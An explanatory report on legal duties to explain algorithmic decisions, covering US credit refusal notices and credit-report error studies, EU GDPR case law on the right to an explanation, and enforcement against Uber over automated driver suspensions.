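# Explanation requirements for algorithmic systems: what they achieve, where they fail, and what carries over to generative AI

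## What an explanation requirement is and what it is meant to achieve

An explanation requirement is a legal duty to tell a person, the public or a regulator why an automated system produced a result, or how the system works. Lenders in the United States have had such a duty since the 1970s, when Congress began requiring them to give rejected applicants specific reasons. The European Union has since included explanation requirements in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (which covers online platforms) and the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). These laws differ in what an organisation has to explain and to whom, partly because "why?" can mean several things.

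Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because software puts her likelihood of repaying below the bank's cut-off. When she asks why, she may want to know which facts counted against her, what rules the bank applies to everybody, whether it had her income right, or what she would have to change to get the loan next year. She may also want a justification for the rules, such as why the time she has spent at one address should matter to a lender. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that both law and computer science have concentrated on describing how a model gets from inputs to results. Neither field says much about why the rules are what they are, which makes it hard to judge whether the decision was defensible. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) points out that the builders of a system want to know if it works as intended and complies with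 equality law, while the person affected by a decision is more likely to ask whether the treatment was fair.

A man opens a video app and finds a clip about an extreme diet at the top of the screen. He might want to know which of his past clicks led to it, how the platform orders videos for everyone, how to stop seeing such clips, or what the company gains by showing them. Less is at stake for him than for the borrower. In *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), written for CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas use nearly the same case (a series on Netflix) to argue that a detailed explanation would not be worth providing. They also note that an accurate explanation may not justify the choice. A system might select content partly by the user's browser or typing speed, which a company could not easily defend as grounds for choosing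 a video. The question also concerns the public. Recital 70 of the Digital Services Act, in the text of the Council of the European Union, refers to the role of these systems in amplifying certain messages and in their viral spread.

### Predictive models, recommender systems and generative models

A predictive model is trained for one task, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay. The developer collects records of past loans, including which borrowers defaulted. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its estimates fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The trained model gives each new applicant a score. The bank chooses the cut-off for refusing a loan, so even a perfect explanation of an applicant's score leaves out part of the reason for a refusal.

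A recommender system selects and orders items such as posts, videos, products or advertisements for a user. The legal definition, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, covers any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information or determine its relative order or prominence, including in search results. The platform typically trains predictive models on records of what users clicked, watched and skipped. For each candidate video, the models estimate how likely the user is to watch it, finish it or share it. The platform combines these estimates into one score using weights its staff have chosen, sorts the videos by score, and adds the user's response to the training data.

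A generative model produces text, images or other content. Developers train a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next word in a very large body of text and adjusting its weights after each error. This is called self-supervised training because the text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label them. Developers usually then train the model further on example answers and ratings of its output. *General-purpose AI models*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts a specialised model that identifies faulty components on a production line with models that have no pre-defined task. The AI Act calls models without a pre-defined task general-purpose models. Its typical example is large generative models, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* notes. Other companies can build these models into their own products, so the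 provider, which develops a model, is often a different organisation from the deployer, which uses it on people.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one result, such as why an applicant got a particular score. A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general. CERRE compares a global explanation to the leaflet in a box of medicine, which lists active ingredients, doses and side effects. A global explanation helps an auditor or a bank's compliance officer, but it doesn't show a borrower what happened in her case. A local explanation does, but she can't tell from it how the bank treats anyone else.

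Some models are simple enough that their rules can serve as the explanation. A decision tree is a series of if-then choices, and a traditional credit scorecard gives points for each fact and adds them up. People can't interpret the raw weights of a neural network, so its developers use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the result. One common type is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the responsibility for the result. Another is the counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the result to change ("with €4,000 more in annual income, the bank would have approved the loan").

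A model's rules can be easy to read and still not make sense. Selbst and Barocas cite a real credit scorecard from around 1980 that gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months. Those who had stayed between six months and about a year and a half got 30, and those who had stayed up to about three and a half years got 27. Applicants had to stay for seven and a half years to get 39 again. The table is easy to follow, but hardly anyone could say why a lender should prefer the newcomer. Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive and distinguish this problem from inscrutability, where a person can inspect the model and still not understand how it works.

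Post-hoc explanations can also be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the result, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A developer can add a component that writes explanations and train it on explanations written by people. Its output will read well, but nothing in the training ties that output to what the model actually did. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where legal consequences follow, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation at face value. Such an explanation can also mislead the borrower. If the letter attributes the decision to her short employment history when the main factor was her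 postcode, she may wait a year without improving her chances.

A complex model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers use indirect tests to judge whether an explanation is faithful to it. Each test has its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results can vary between tasks and models. The thesis treats how to measure faithfulness as an open problem.

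### What lawmakers want explanations to do

A 1976 Senate report, quoted by Selbst and Barocas, gave two reasons for requiring American creditors to explain their decisions. The first was educational, since rejected applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". This purpose is now known as recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances to get a better result from the system next time. The second was that creditors would be effectively discouraged from discriminating only if they knew they had to explain their decisions. This argument combines two aims, exposing discrimination and making organisations behave better in the first place.

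European law puts more weight on contestation, in which a person challenges a decision as wrong and seeks to have it reversed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a ruling that an explanation under the GDPR must enable the person to understand and challenge the automated decision. The AI Act's preamble, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*, likewise describes the explanation as a basis for people to exercise their rights. Contestation overlaps with finding errors, but errors also matter to people other than the person affected by the decision. In an example from CERRE, a bank employee who receives an alert about possible money laundering needs to see what triggered it before reporting a customer to the police.

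Scholars have disagreed about how closely explanation and contestation are linked. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), read the GDPR as making no explicit link between the two. On their reading, an explanation might help someone contest a decision but was not a precondition. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) takes the opposite view, that explanation seems to be a prerequisite. The Court's ruling favours a close link, and in practice it is hard to see how the borrower could argue against grounds she doesn't know.

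Respecting people's dignity is the least practical purpose of explanation requirements and perhaps the most widely felt. On this view, an organisation owes people reasons because they are people, even when the reasons change nothing. Selbst and Barocas find this concern in European data protection law and, less directly, in American law. They accept that explanation has inherent value, but object that this value is hard to weigh against accuracy or fairness and offers little guidance on what kind of explanation to give.

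The purposes call for different information, as the borrower's case shows.

| Purpose | What someone has to learn | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | The grounds on which the bank refused her | Nothing further is strictly needed |
| Finding errors | Which data the bank used and what values it held | The bank corrects the data or the model and decides again |
| Contestation | The grounds and the rules behind them | A person with authority reviews the decision and can reverse it |
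| Recourse | Which changes within her control would alter the result | She makes the change and a later application succeeds |
| Detecting discrimination | How the bank treats comparable groups of applicants | A regulator, a court or the bank itself acts |
| Better conduct | What the bank would have to admit if asked | The bank drops rules that it could not defend |

Some of these aims conflict. With recourse, the borrower accepts the bank's rule and adapts to it. Selbst and Barocas object that this shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from a system's designers to the people it affects. With contestation, the borrower can challenge the rule itself. A letter with the advice "reduce your card balance" may work well for recourse but be close to useless for contestation.

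### The four steps

An explanation requirement can achieve any of these aims only if it applies to the case, someone produces an explanation, the recipient understands it, and someone then corrects something.

Explanation requirements don't cover many algorithmic decisions. The AI Act's right to an explanation, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, applies only to decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain listed high-risk systems. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Video recommendations will rarely qualify. Under the GDPR, coverage depends largely on whether the decision was fully automated.

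Where a duty applies, the organisation that owes the explanation may be unable to give a good one. It may have bought the score from a company that treats the method as a trade secret, or it may rely on a post-hoc method whose faithfulness it can't establish. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that the prevailing methods often cannot reveal the actual reasons for a decision, help a person plan or support a moral or legal judgement. If they are right, a lender could follow accepted practice and still send letters that serve none of the purposes in the table.

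A correct explanation can also fail because its reader can't understand or use it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. But simplifying an explanation means leaving things out, and CERRE observes that some of the omitted details may be important to at least some users. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) contends that technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers because they were designed for developers. On that argument, the borrower is owed a rationale for the decision in terms she can use.

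Correction is the step that explanation laws most easily fail to guarantee. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) cites the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who warn of an "illusion of a legal right" in which an organisation may keep making poor automated decisions so long as it supplies some explanation, even one that nobody can use to challenge the outcome. The borrower may understand that the bank had her income wrong and still need documents to prove it and an official willing to look at them. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that the right to contest may become meaningless without access to the necessary evidence.

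A failure at any one of these steps can defeat the purpose, and moderate failures compound. If each step succeeded for 80 per cent of the people who reached it (an invented figure), only about 41 in every 100 would reach a correction. Better conduct is a partial exception, because a bank can drop an indefensible rule before it sends any letters. But it has little reason to do so if it can produce a plausible letter whatever its model does.

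## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Credit offers the longest record of what happens after a legislature requires reasons for decisions. Two federal laws apply in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons when they turn applicants down. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates credit bureaus, the companies that compile people's borrowing records into credit reports, and lets people see and dispute what is in their reports. Lenders can meet their notice duties under both laws with a single letter, the adverse action notice.

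The detailed rules under ECOA are in Regulation B. The Federal Reserve wrote them until July 2011, when Congress transferred the task to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), as the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) records. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give its reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. Section 1002.9(b)(2) requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

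The official commentary on this rule, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one such as "age of automobile" whose connection to repaying a debt may be unclear to the applicant. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer then rejects her, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

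Lenders still need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Congress seems to have expected more. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes a passage on the purpose of notices in which the applicant learns that the problem is "their short residence in the area". On the scorecard from around 1980 described earlier, someone who had spent three years at an address got fewer points than a newcomer, so a rejected applicant told only "length of residence" would probably have guessed the wrong direction.

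The FCRA part of the notice concerns the data. When a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it, and the applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them). The Federal Reserve Board (2011) added this information to the model notices. Listing the key factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score, and the lender may have refused the loan for another reason, such as the applicant's income.

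### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

Suppose a lender gives points for the length of an applicant's credit history, how much of her available credit she uses, and the number of recent inquiries from other lenders. The pass mark is 100, and she scores 75. To find the principal reason for refusing her, the lender compares her points on each factor with an average. The commentary accepts either the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or the average for all applicants.

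| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just pass | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of history | 20 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Credit use | 45 | 35 | None | 40 | None |
| Recent inquiries | 10 | 25 | 15 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 100 | | 100 | |

Her main problem is a short credit history if the lender compares her with the average for applicants who just pass, but recent inquiries if it uses the average for all applicants. The rule allows either answer. A lender that gave two reasons would list the same two either way, but real scorecards can have many more factors than fit on a notice, so the choice of average can determine whether a factor is listed at all.

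The choice affects what she does next. She can stop applying for other loans, but she can only lengthen her credit history by waiting. Neither change alone would be enough for her to pass. Matching the average credit history of applicants who just pass would bring her score to 95 points, and doing the same for inquiries would bring it to 90. The lender does not have to include any of these figures in its list of reasons.

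Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly define a principal reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) makes a good case for comparing the applicant with the average of those near the pass mark. A notice should explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and should show the applicant where she fell short of qualifying. In the example, people pass with about 25 points for inquiries, so the average of 30 among applicants in general has no bearing on what she needs.

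A scorecard shows the lender what each factor contributed, but a machine-learning model may respond to combinations of factors. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 units to an applicant's estimated risk, though neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 units and inquiries add 2.5. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) describes a method that uses Shapley values to divide a score among the factors behind it. This method would assign 2 units each to history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or credit use would remove the full 4 units. If a credit bureau had the applicant's card balances wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check them.

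Ranking factors by what each would change on its own doesn't solve the problem. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, an applicant for whom both are bad gains nothing by fixing only one, so neither factor would get any weight in the ranking.

### How often credit reports are wrong

Even a notice that is vague about reasons may do some good by sending people to their credit reports. How much good depends on how many reports contain errors that matter. Nobody had measured this well before Congress ordered a national study. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) describes the results.

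The researchers began with a random sample of 174,680 people from the files of the three national credit bureaus. People with low scores answered invitations less often, so the researchers invited more of them and offered them $75 instead of $25. In total, 1,001 people took part. Each reviewed their reports by phone with a trained associate, 2,968 reports in all. When a participant alleged an error that could affect a score, the associate drafted a dispute letter, which the participant signed and sent to the bureau under the normal FCRA procedure. At least eight weeks later, the associates obtained the disputed reports again, and FICO, whose scores most lenders use, calculated how the changes had affected the participant's score.

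Of the 1,001 participants, 262 (26 per cent) alleged at least one potentially material error. The bureaus changed a report for 206 of them, or 21 per cent of all participants. Scores changed for 129 people (13 per cent), rising for 120 and falling for 9. The rise moved 52 people (5 per cent) into a better risk tier, where a lender might offer a cheaper car loan. More than half of the 129 changes were under 20 points. According to the FTC, only about one participant in 250 had a change of more than 100 points.

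The error rates look lower when counted by report instead of by person. *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies* (Turner, Varghese and colleagues, 2013) puts the share of reports with any potential inaccuracy at 23.9 per cent in the FTC study. Scores rose after disputes on 6.6 per cent of reports, and by 25 points or more on 2 per cent. An earlier study by PERC, the research group Turner and colleagues belong to, found corresponding figures of 19.1 per cent, 3.1 per cent and just under 1 per cent. Turner and colleagues conclude that errors with a large effect are uncommon. The FTC notes that the credit bureaus' trade association paid for the PERC study. It also prefers to count people, since lenders often combine an applicant's three reports. The per-person figure is also more useful for a rejected borrower.

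The FTC's figures could err in either direction. The agency counted an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the report, but a bureau can be wrong. Another 56 people disputed something and got no change, while 109 got only some of the changes they asked for. Only 3.9 per cent of those invited took part. Participants had a trained helper and a ready-made letter, which rejected applicants don't normally get. But the FTC's pilot studies found that people with lower scores were more likely to have material errors, so rejected applicants probably have more to correct than the average participant.

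### From a refusal to a correction

Refusals do lead people to get their credit reports. *Consumer Credit* (Hillman, 2003), a statement to the Senate from the GAO, Congress's audit office, cites figures from the credit bureaus' trade association. Bureaus disclosed roughly 16 million reports to consumers, and 84 per cent of these followed a refusal or similar decision. Price must explain some of this, since rejected applicants got their reports free when most other people had to pay.

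Few rejected applicants get a new decision, though. Hillman also describes a 1992 study by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for the industry. Of 15,703 people refused credit, 1,223 (about 8 per cent) asked for their report. Of these, 304 disputed an error, and 36 had the refusal reversed by the time of the study. The industry cited the 36 as evidence that errors rarely cost people credit. But most of those refused, 14,480 people, never asked for their report. Those who asked may have had more reason to suspect a mistake. Even if the others had errors only half as often, about 1,800 of them would have had something to dispute.

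Vague reasons may be part of the problem. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites analysts who argue that the notices are rarely actionable or consumer-friendly and so have limited practical value. Readers also need some background knowledge. In a GAO survey published in 2005, most people knew they could dispute information in their credit reports, and 18 per cent had done so, but many did not know that using all of their available credit could lower their score. Someone who did not know this could take "credit use" on a notice to mean that she should borrow more.

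A dispute can end without a correction or an explanation. A year after the FTC study, the researchers interviewed 121 participants whose disputes had left at least one item unchanged. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau was right and 84 still believed the report was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to give up, most often because the error no longer seemed important or they had lost interest. Forty per cent of the 121 said the bureau had never told them the outcome, and of the 56 who remembered hearing, 29 said it gave no explanation. These are people's recollections after a year, but they suggest that the duty to explain a credit refusal often leads to a dispute that the bureau rejects without explaining why. Corrections did tend to last, with only 2 of 202 people finding that negative information had reappeared.

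Consumer Reports' *Errors and Gotchas* (2014) faults credit bureaus for how they investigate disputes. They typically accept the word of the company that supplied the data, even if it hasn't provided evidence. This makes it harder for borrowers to get errors corrected.

None of these studies compares similar applicants who did and did not receive a notice. They show that credit reports contain errors worth correcting and that some rejected applicants correct them, but not how many would have done so without the notice.

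### Complex models and the two circulars

The duty could also change which models lenders use. *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation* (2018) describes lending law as a complication for machine learning, because any system used to extend credit must be able to give the reasons for a refusal. Taken strictly, that would favour scorecards. Yet lenders have also adopted machine-learning models, and Shanklin and colleagues list several tools for producing notices from them. The duty seems to have created a demand for post-hoc explanations as well as a reason to keep models simple. It is hard to say which effect has been larger, since the evidence doesn't include a count of lenders that rejected a more complex model because of the duty.

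The CFPB addressed such models in two circulars, which are published statements of how it reads the law. Under *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), lenders who base credit decisions on complex algorithms still owe applicants specific reasons, even when they can't work out what their own model did. In a footnote, which *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* discusses, the CFPB warned that explanations from "approximate models" might not be accurate enough for Regulation B. The warning covered many post-hoc methods, because they work by approximating the original model.

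Circular 2023-03 concerned the sample forms attached to Regulation B, which list common reasons for refusing credit with boxes to tick. According to *Pramana* (2026), a paper on verifying what AI agents report, a ticked box cannot replace the actual reason. If a model had scored an applicant lower for something not on the list, the lender had to write out that reason instead of ticking the nearest match.

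The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a batch of 67 documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The batch included a 2022 circular on how to investigate disputed credit reports and one on algorithmic scores in hiring. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

The withdrawal changes little for sample forms, because the commentary still requires lenders to give the actual reasons. A lender that ticks a convenient but wrong box still breaks the rule. The withdrawal matters more for post-hoc methods, because neither the regulation nor the commentary mentions approximate models. A lender now has more room to argue that a reasonable approximation is accurate enough.

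### The rule in late 2026

The duty to give reasons is still in force in December 2026. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April, effective 21 July, but the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) lists changes only to disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still includes notification of adverse action among the subjects the regulation covers.

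The amendments do weaken one of the original purposes of notices, which was to discourage discrimination. The CFPB now takes the position that ECOA creates no liability for disparate impact, where a practice looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. A notice might reveal that a lender penalises something common in one ethnic group, but under the amended rule that effect alone would not be a violation. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). In May the CFPB also dropped the reasons for refusals from the data it will collect on small-business lending, which will make it harder for outsiders to compare the reasons lenders give to different groups of business owners.

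The Federal Reserve has warned that new kinds of data, such as rent and employment records, can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The article adds that when a lender refuses an applicant because of her rental history, her rights depend on how the lender obtained the record.

Colorado will soon go further than federal law. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show a customer all the data AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and provide a way to correct it. Customers could then correct mistakes that a credit bureau never sees, such as an income figure the bank entered wrongly. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, as PYMNTS's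 *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports, so they can apply to borrowers long after a lender has approved the loan.

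## The right to an explanation in European law

Europe's right to an explanation grew out of restrictions on automated decisions, whereas the US Congress required lenders to give reasons for a refusal whether a person or a program had made it. A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing assessments of people's behaviour solely on automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended this restriction to other decisions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, authorities barely enforced the directive's rule, and cases picked up only after the GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018.

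### What the GDPR provides

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the law's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must provide safeguards under Article 22(3), including at least the right to have a human intervene, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

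Articles 13 to 15 use the same words to require an organisation to tell people that it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" as well as the significance and expected consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks what it holds.

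None of these articles mentions an explanation of a decision. Only Recital 71, in the preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't themselves create duties. If an online lender's software turned down the borrower from the earlier sections, she could clearly demand a human review and some information about the system, but the articles left it unclear whether she could also demand the reasons for her own refusal.

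### The dispute over whether the right existed

Goodman and Flaxman (2016) started the debate with *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, a short paper for computer scientists. They wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an organisation would at least have to describe how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that someone could tell which features matter most or whether belonging to a minority lowers an applicant's chances.

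A year later Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. Their argument depends on the difference between global and local explanations. An organisation can give only a global explanation before it has made a decision. The popular idea of the right was a right to a local explanation after the decision, and they looked for that right in each part of the GDPR that might contain it.

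Article 22(3) lists safeguards but does not include explanation. Wachter and colleagues found that the omission was deliberate. In 2013 a European Parliament report proposed putting a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" into the binding article. The Council, which represents the member states, suggested placing it in the preamble, and the final text did so. Articles 13 and 14 do not provide the right either, because organisations have to give the required information around the time they collect the data, usually before there is a decision to explain. A person can use Article 15 later, but it has the same wording as Articles 13 and 14, and Wachter and colleagues argued from the history of the 1995 Directive that it too covers only the general workings of a system. They called the right that the law does provide a "right to be informed".

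The argument from drafting history is hard to rebut for Article 22, but it doesn't settle what "meaningful information" means in Article 15. Selbst and Powles based their reply, *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), on that phrase. They argued that the information has to be meaningful to the person receiving it, who presumably has no technical training. They proposed to test this by what she can do with it, which should at least include understanding the decision well enough to contest it or to see whether she has a discrimination claim. They opposed a fixed format, such as a compulsory list of principal factors, because it might rule out complex models that an organisation could usefully explain in another way.

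Selbst and Powles also disputed the distinction between global and local explanations. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same inputs, so a complete account of the system would let anyone work out an individual result. With a scorecard, for example, a borrower could add up her own points. The argument helps less with a neural network, because no company will give her a complete account that she can follow. Selbst and Powles didn't claim that the GDPR requires a complete account, so their case depends more on the word "meaningful" than on how models work.

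Edwards and Veale were sceptical for different reasons. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* they called the law restrictive, unclear or even paradoxical about when the right arises, and doubted that the explanations computer scientists had developed would match what lawyers meant by the logic of processing. Even if the right existed, they did not expect it to fully remedy the harm algorithms do.

### When a score counts as a decision

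The Court of Justice first had to decide whether a credit bureau that scores a person, or the lender that uses the score, makes the decision about them. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells scores to lenders. When a woman asked how it had calculated hers, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. The German data protection authority declined to order SCHUFA to disclose more, and she challenged that refusal in the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

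SCHUFA made no loans. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA didn't have to provide information about how it calculated the score, and the bank didn't know. The Court closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Michalsons. The evidence before the Court was that a low SCHUFA score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

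The judgment also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes. An organisation therefore needs one of the three exceptions before it starts automating decisions. Wachter and colleagues had left open whether the article, which is worded as a right, instead let organisations automate freely until somebody objected. The Court sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided an exception for credit scoring.

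"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. A bank that turns down nearly everyone below a certain score is clearly covered, while one that treats the score as one of ten inputs and often lends to people with low scores probably isn't. The applicant can't easily find out which kind of bank she is dealing with. In the United States she wouldn't need to, because the duty to give reasons doesn't depend on how a lender reached its decision.

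### What the organisation must explain

In the second case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her score was good. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her either meaningful information about the logic involved or a sufficient reason for withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do to comply.

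*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) sets out the Court's reasoning. The Court first compared the different language versions of Article 15 and treated them as complementary. (Selbst and Powles had already noted that the French text refers to useful information where the English has "meaningful".) It then considered requirements elsewhere in the GDPR that organisations communicate concisely and in plain language. Finally, it reasoned that the right of access is meant to help people use their rights under Article 22(3), above all the right to contest a decision, which they can't do effectively without an explanation of that decision. The Court concluded that Article 15 gives a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile.

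The ruling largely ended the dispute. Selbst and Powles had found the right in Article 15 and tied its content to what a person could do with the explanation, and the Court took much the same approach. Wachter and colleagues had accepted that future case law might create such a right, but they expected judges to base it on the safeguards in Article 22. Their warning about scope still holds, because the ruling covers only decisions to which Article 22 applies.

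The person must be able to understand which of her data the organisation used and how. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepts neither a bare algorithm nor a detailed description of every step. The Court suggests that a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far different data would have changed the result, could be appropriate, but companies can choose another form. Europe now appears to require more than the American notice does, because a US lender can name the data, such as "length of residence", without saying how it used them.

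Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The person may still never see the weights used in her score. The Court also held that a country can't have a rule that normally denies access when a trade secret is at stake.

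Ljubiša Metikoš, a legal researcher in Amsterdam, thinks the ruling both confirms and weakens the right. In *A Procedural Sedative* (2025) he argues that the GDPR provides a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. Companies write the explanations themselves and have an interest in avoiding blame. Because the Court excludes technical detail, people outside the company have little to check the explanation against. He adds that data protection authorities are already overloaded, so a company can use the trade-secret procedure to delay.

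His claim about accuracy goes further than the ruling does. The Court requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", which a plausible but unfaithful explanation doesn't describe. In practice, though, a customer who receives a neat but wrong explanation has no way to tell. Delay isn't inevitable. Rijo reports that on 28 May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

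### The right in practice

Drivers for ride-hailing apps brought some of the first cases. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on three of them, two brought against Uber and one against Ola. According to *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), this was the first time a court had recognised a GDPR right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. The court found that Ola had made a fully automated decision and had to explain the logic behind it to the drivers.

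The drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud were less successful. Uber told the court that its software only flagged possible fraud and that an "Operational Risk team" then decided whether to end the driver's contract. Gellert and colleagues explain that the drivers didn't contest this statement, and Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven, so the court found no fully automated decision. The extra protections for automated decisions therefore didn't apply. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, Uber still had to hand over data about the alleged fraud.

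This exposes a weakness in the law that neither Court of Justice judgment removes. The right depends on what happened inside the company, which usually only the company knows. European data protection authorities have tried to limit the problem through guidelines under which a human reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the result. A driver would still need evidence that the reviewer approved every alert within seconds. Global Data Review's *Amsterdam court gives red light to Uber and Ola appeal* reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found both companies had failed to inform drivers adequately about how they processed drivers' data.

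Regulators can investigate practices that drivers can't investigate themselves. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* cites Articles 22 and 13 as the grounds. Between 2018 and 2022 Uber automatically suspended drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. It also failed to inform drivers sufficiently about these automated decisions.

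*Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, describes these suspensions and removals as made entirely without human intervention. That doesn't contradict the 2021 judgment, which concerned permanent removals for fraud, but it shows that findings can depend heavily on which decision an investigator examines. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports that the fine is the second largest under the GDPR and that a spokesperson told Reuters Uber's policies include human reviews.

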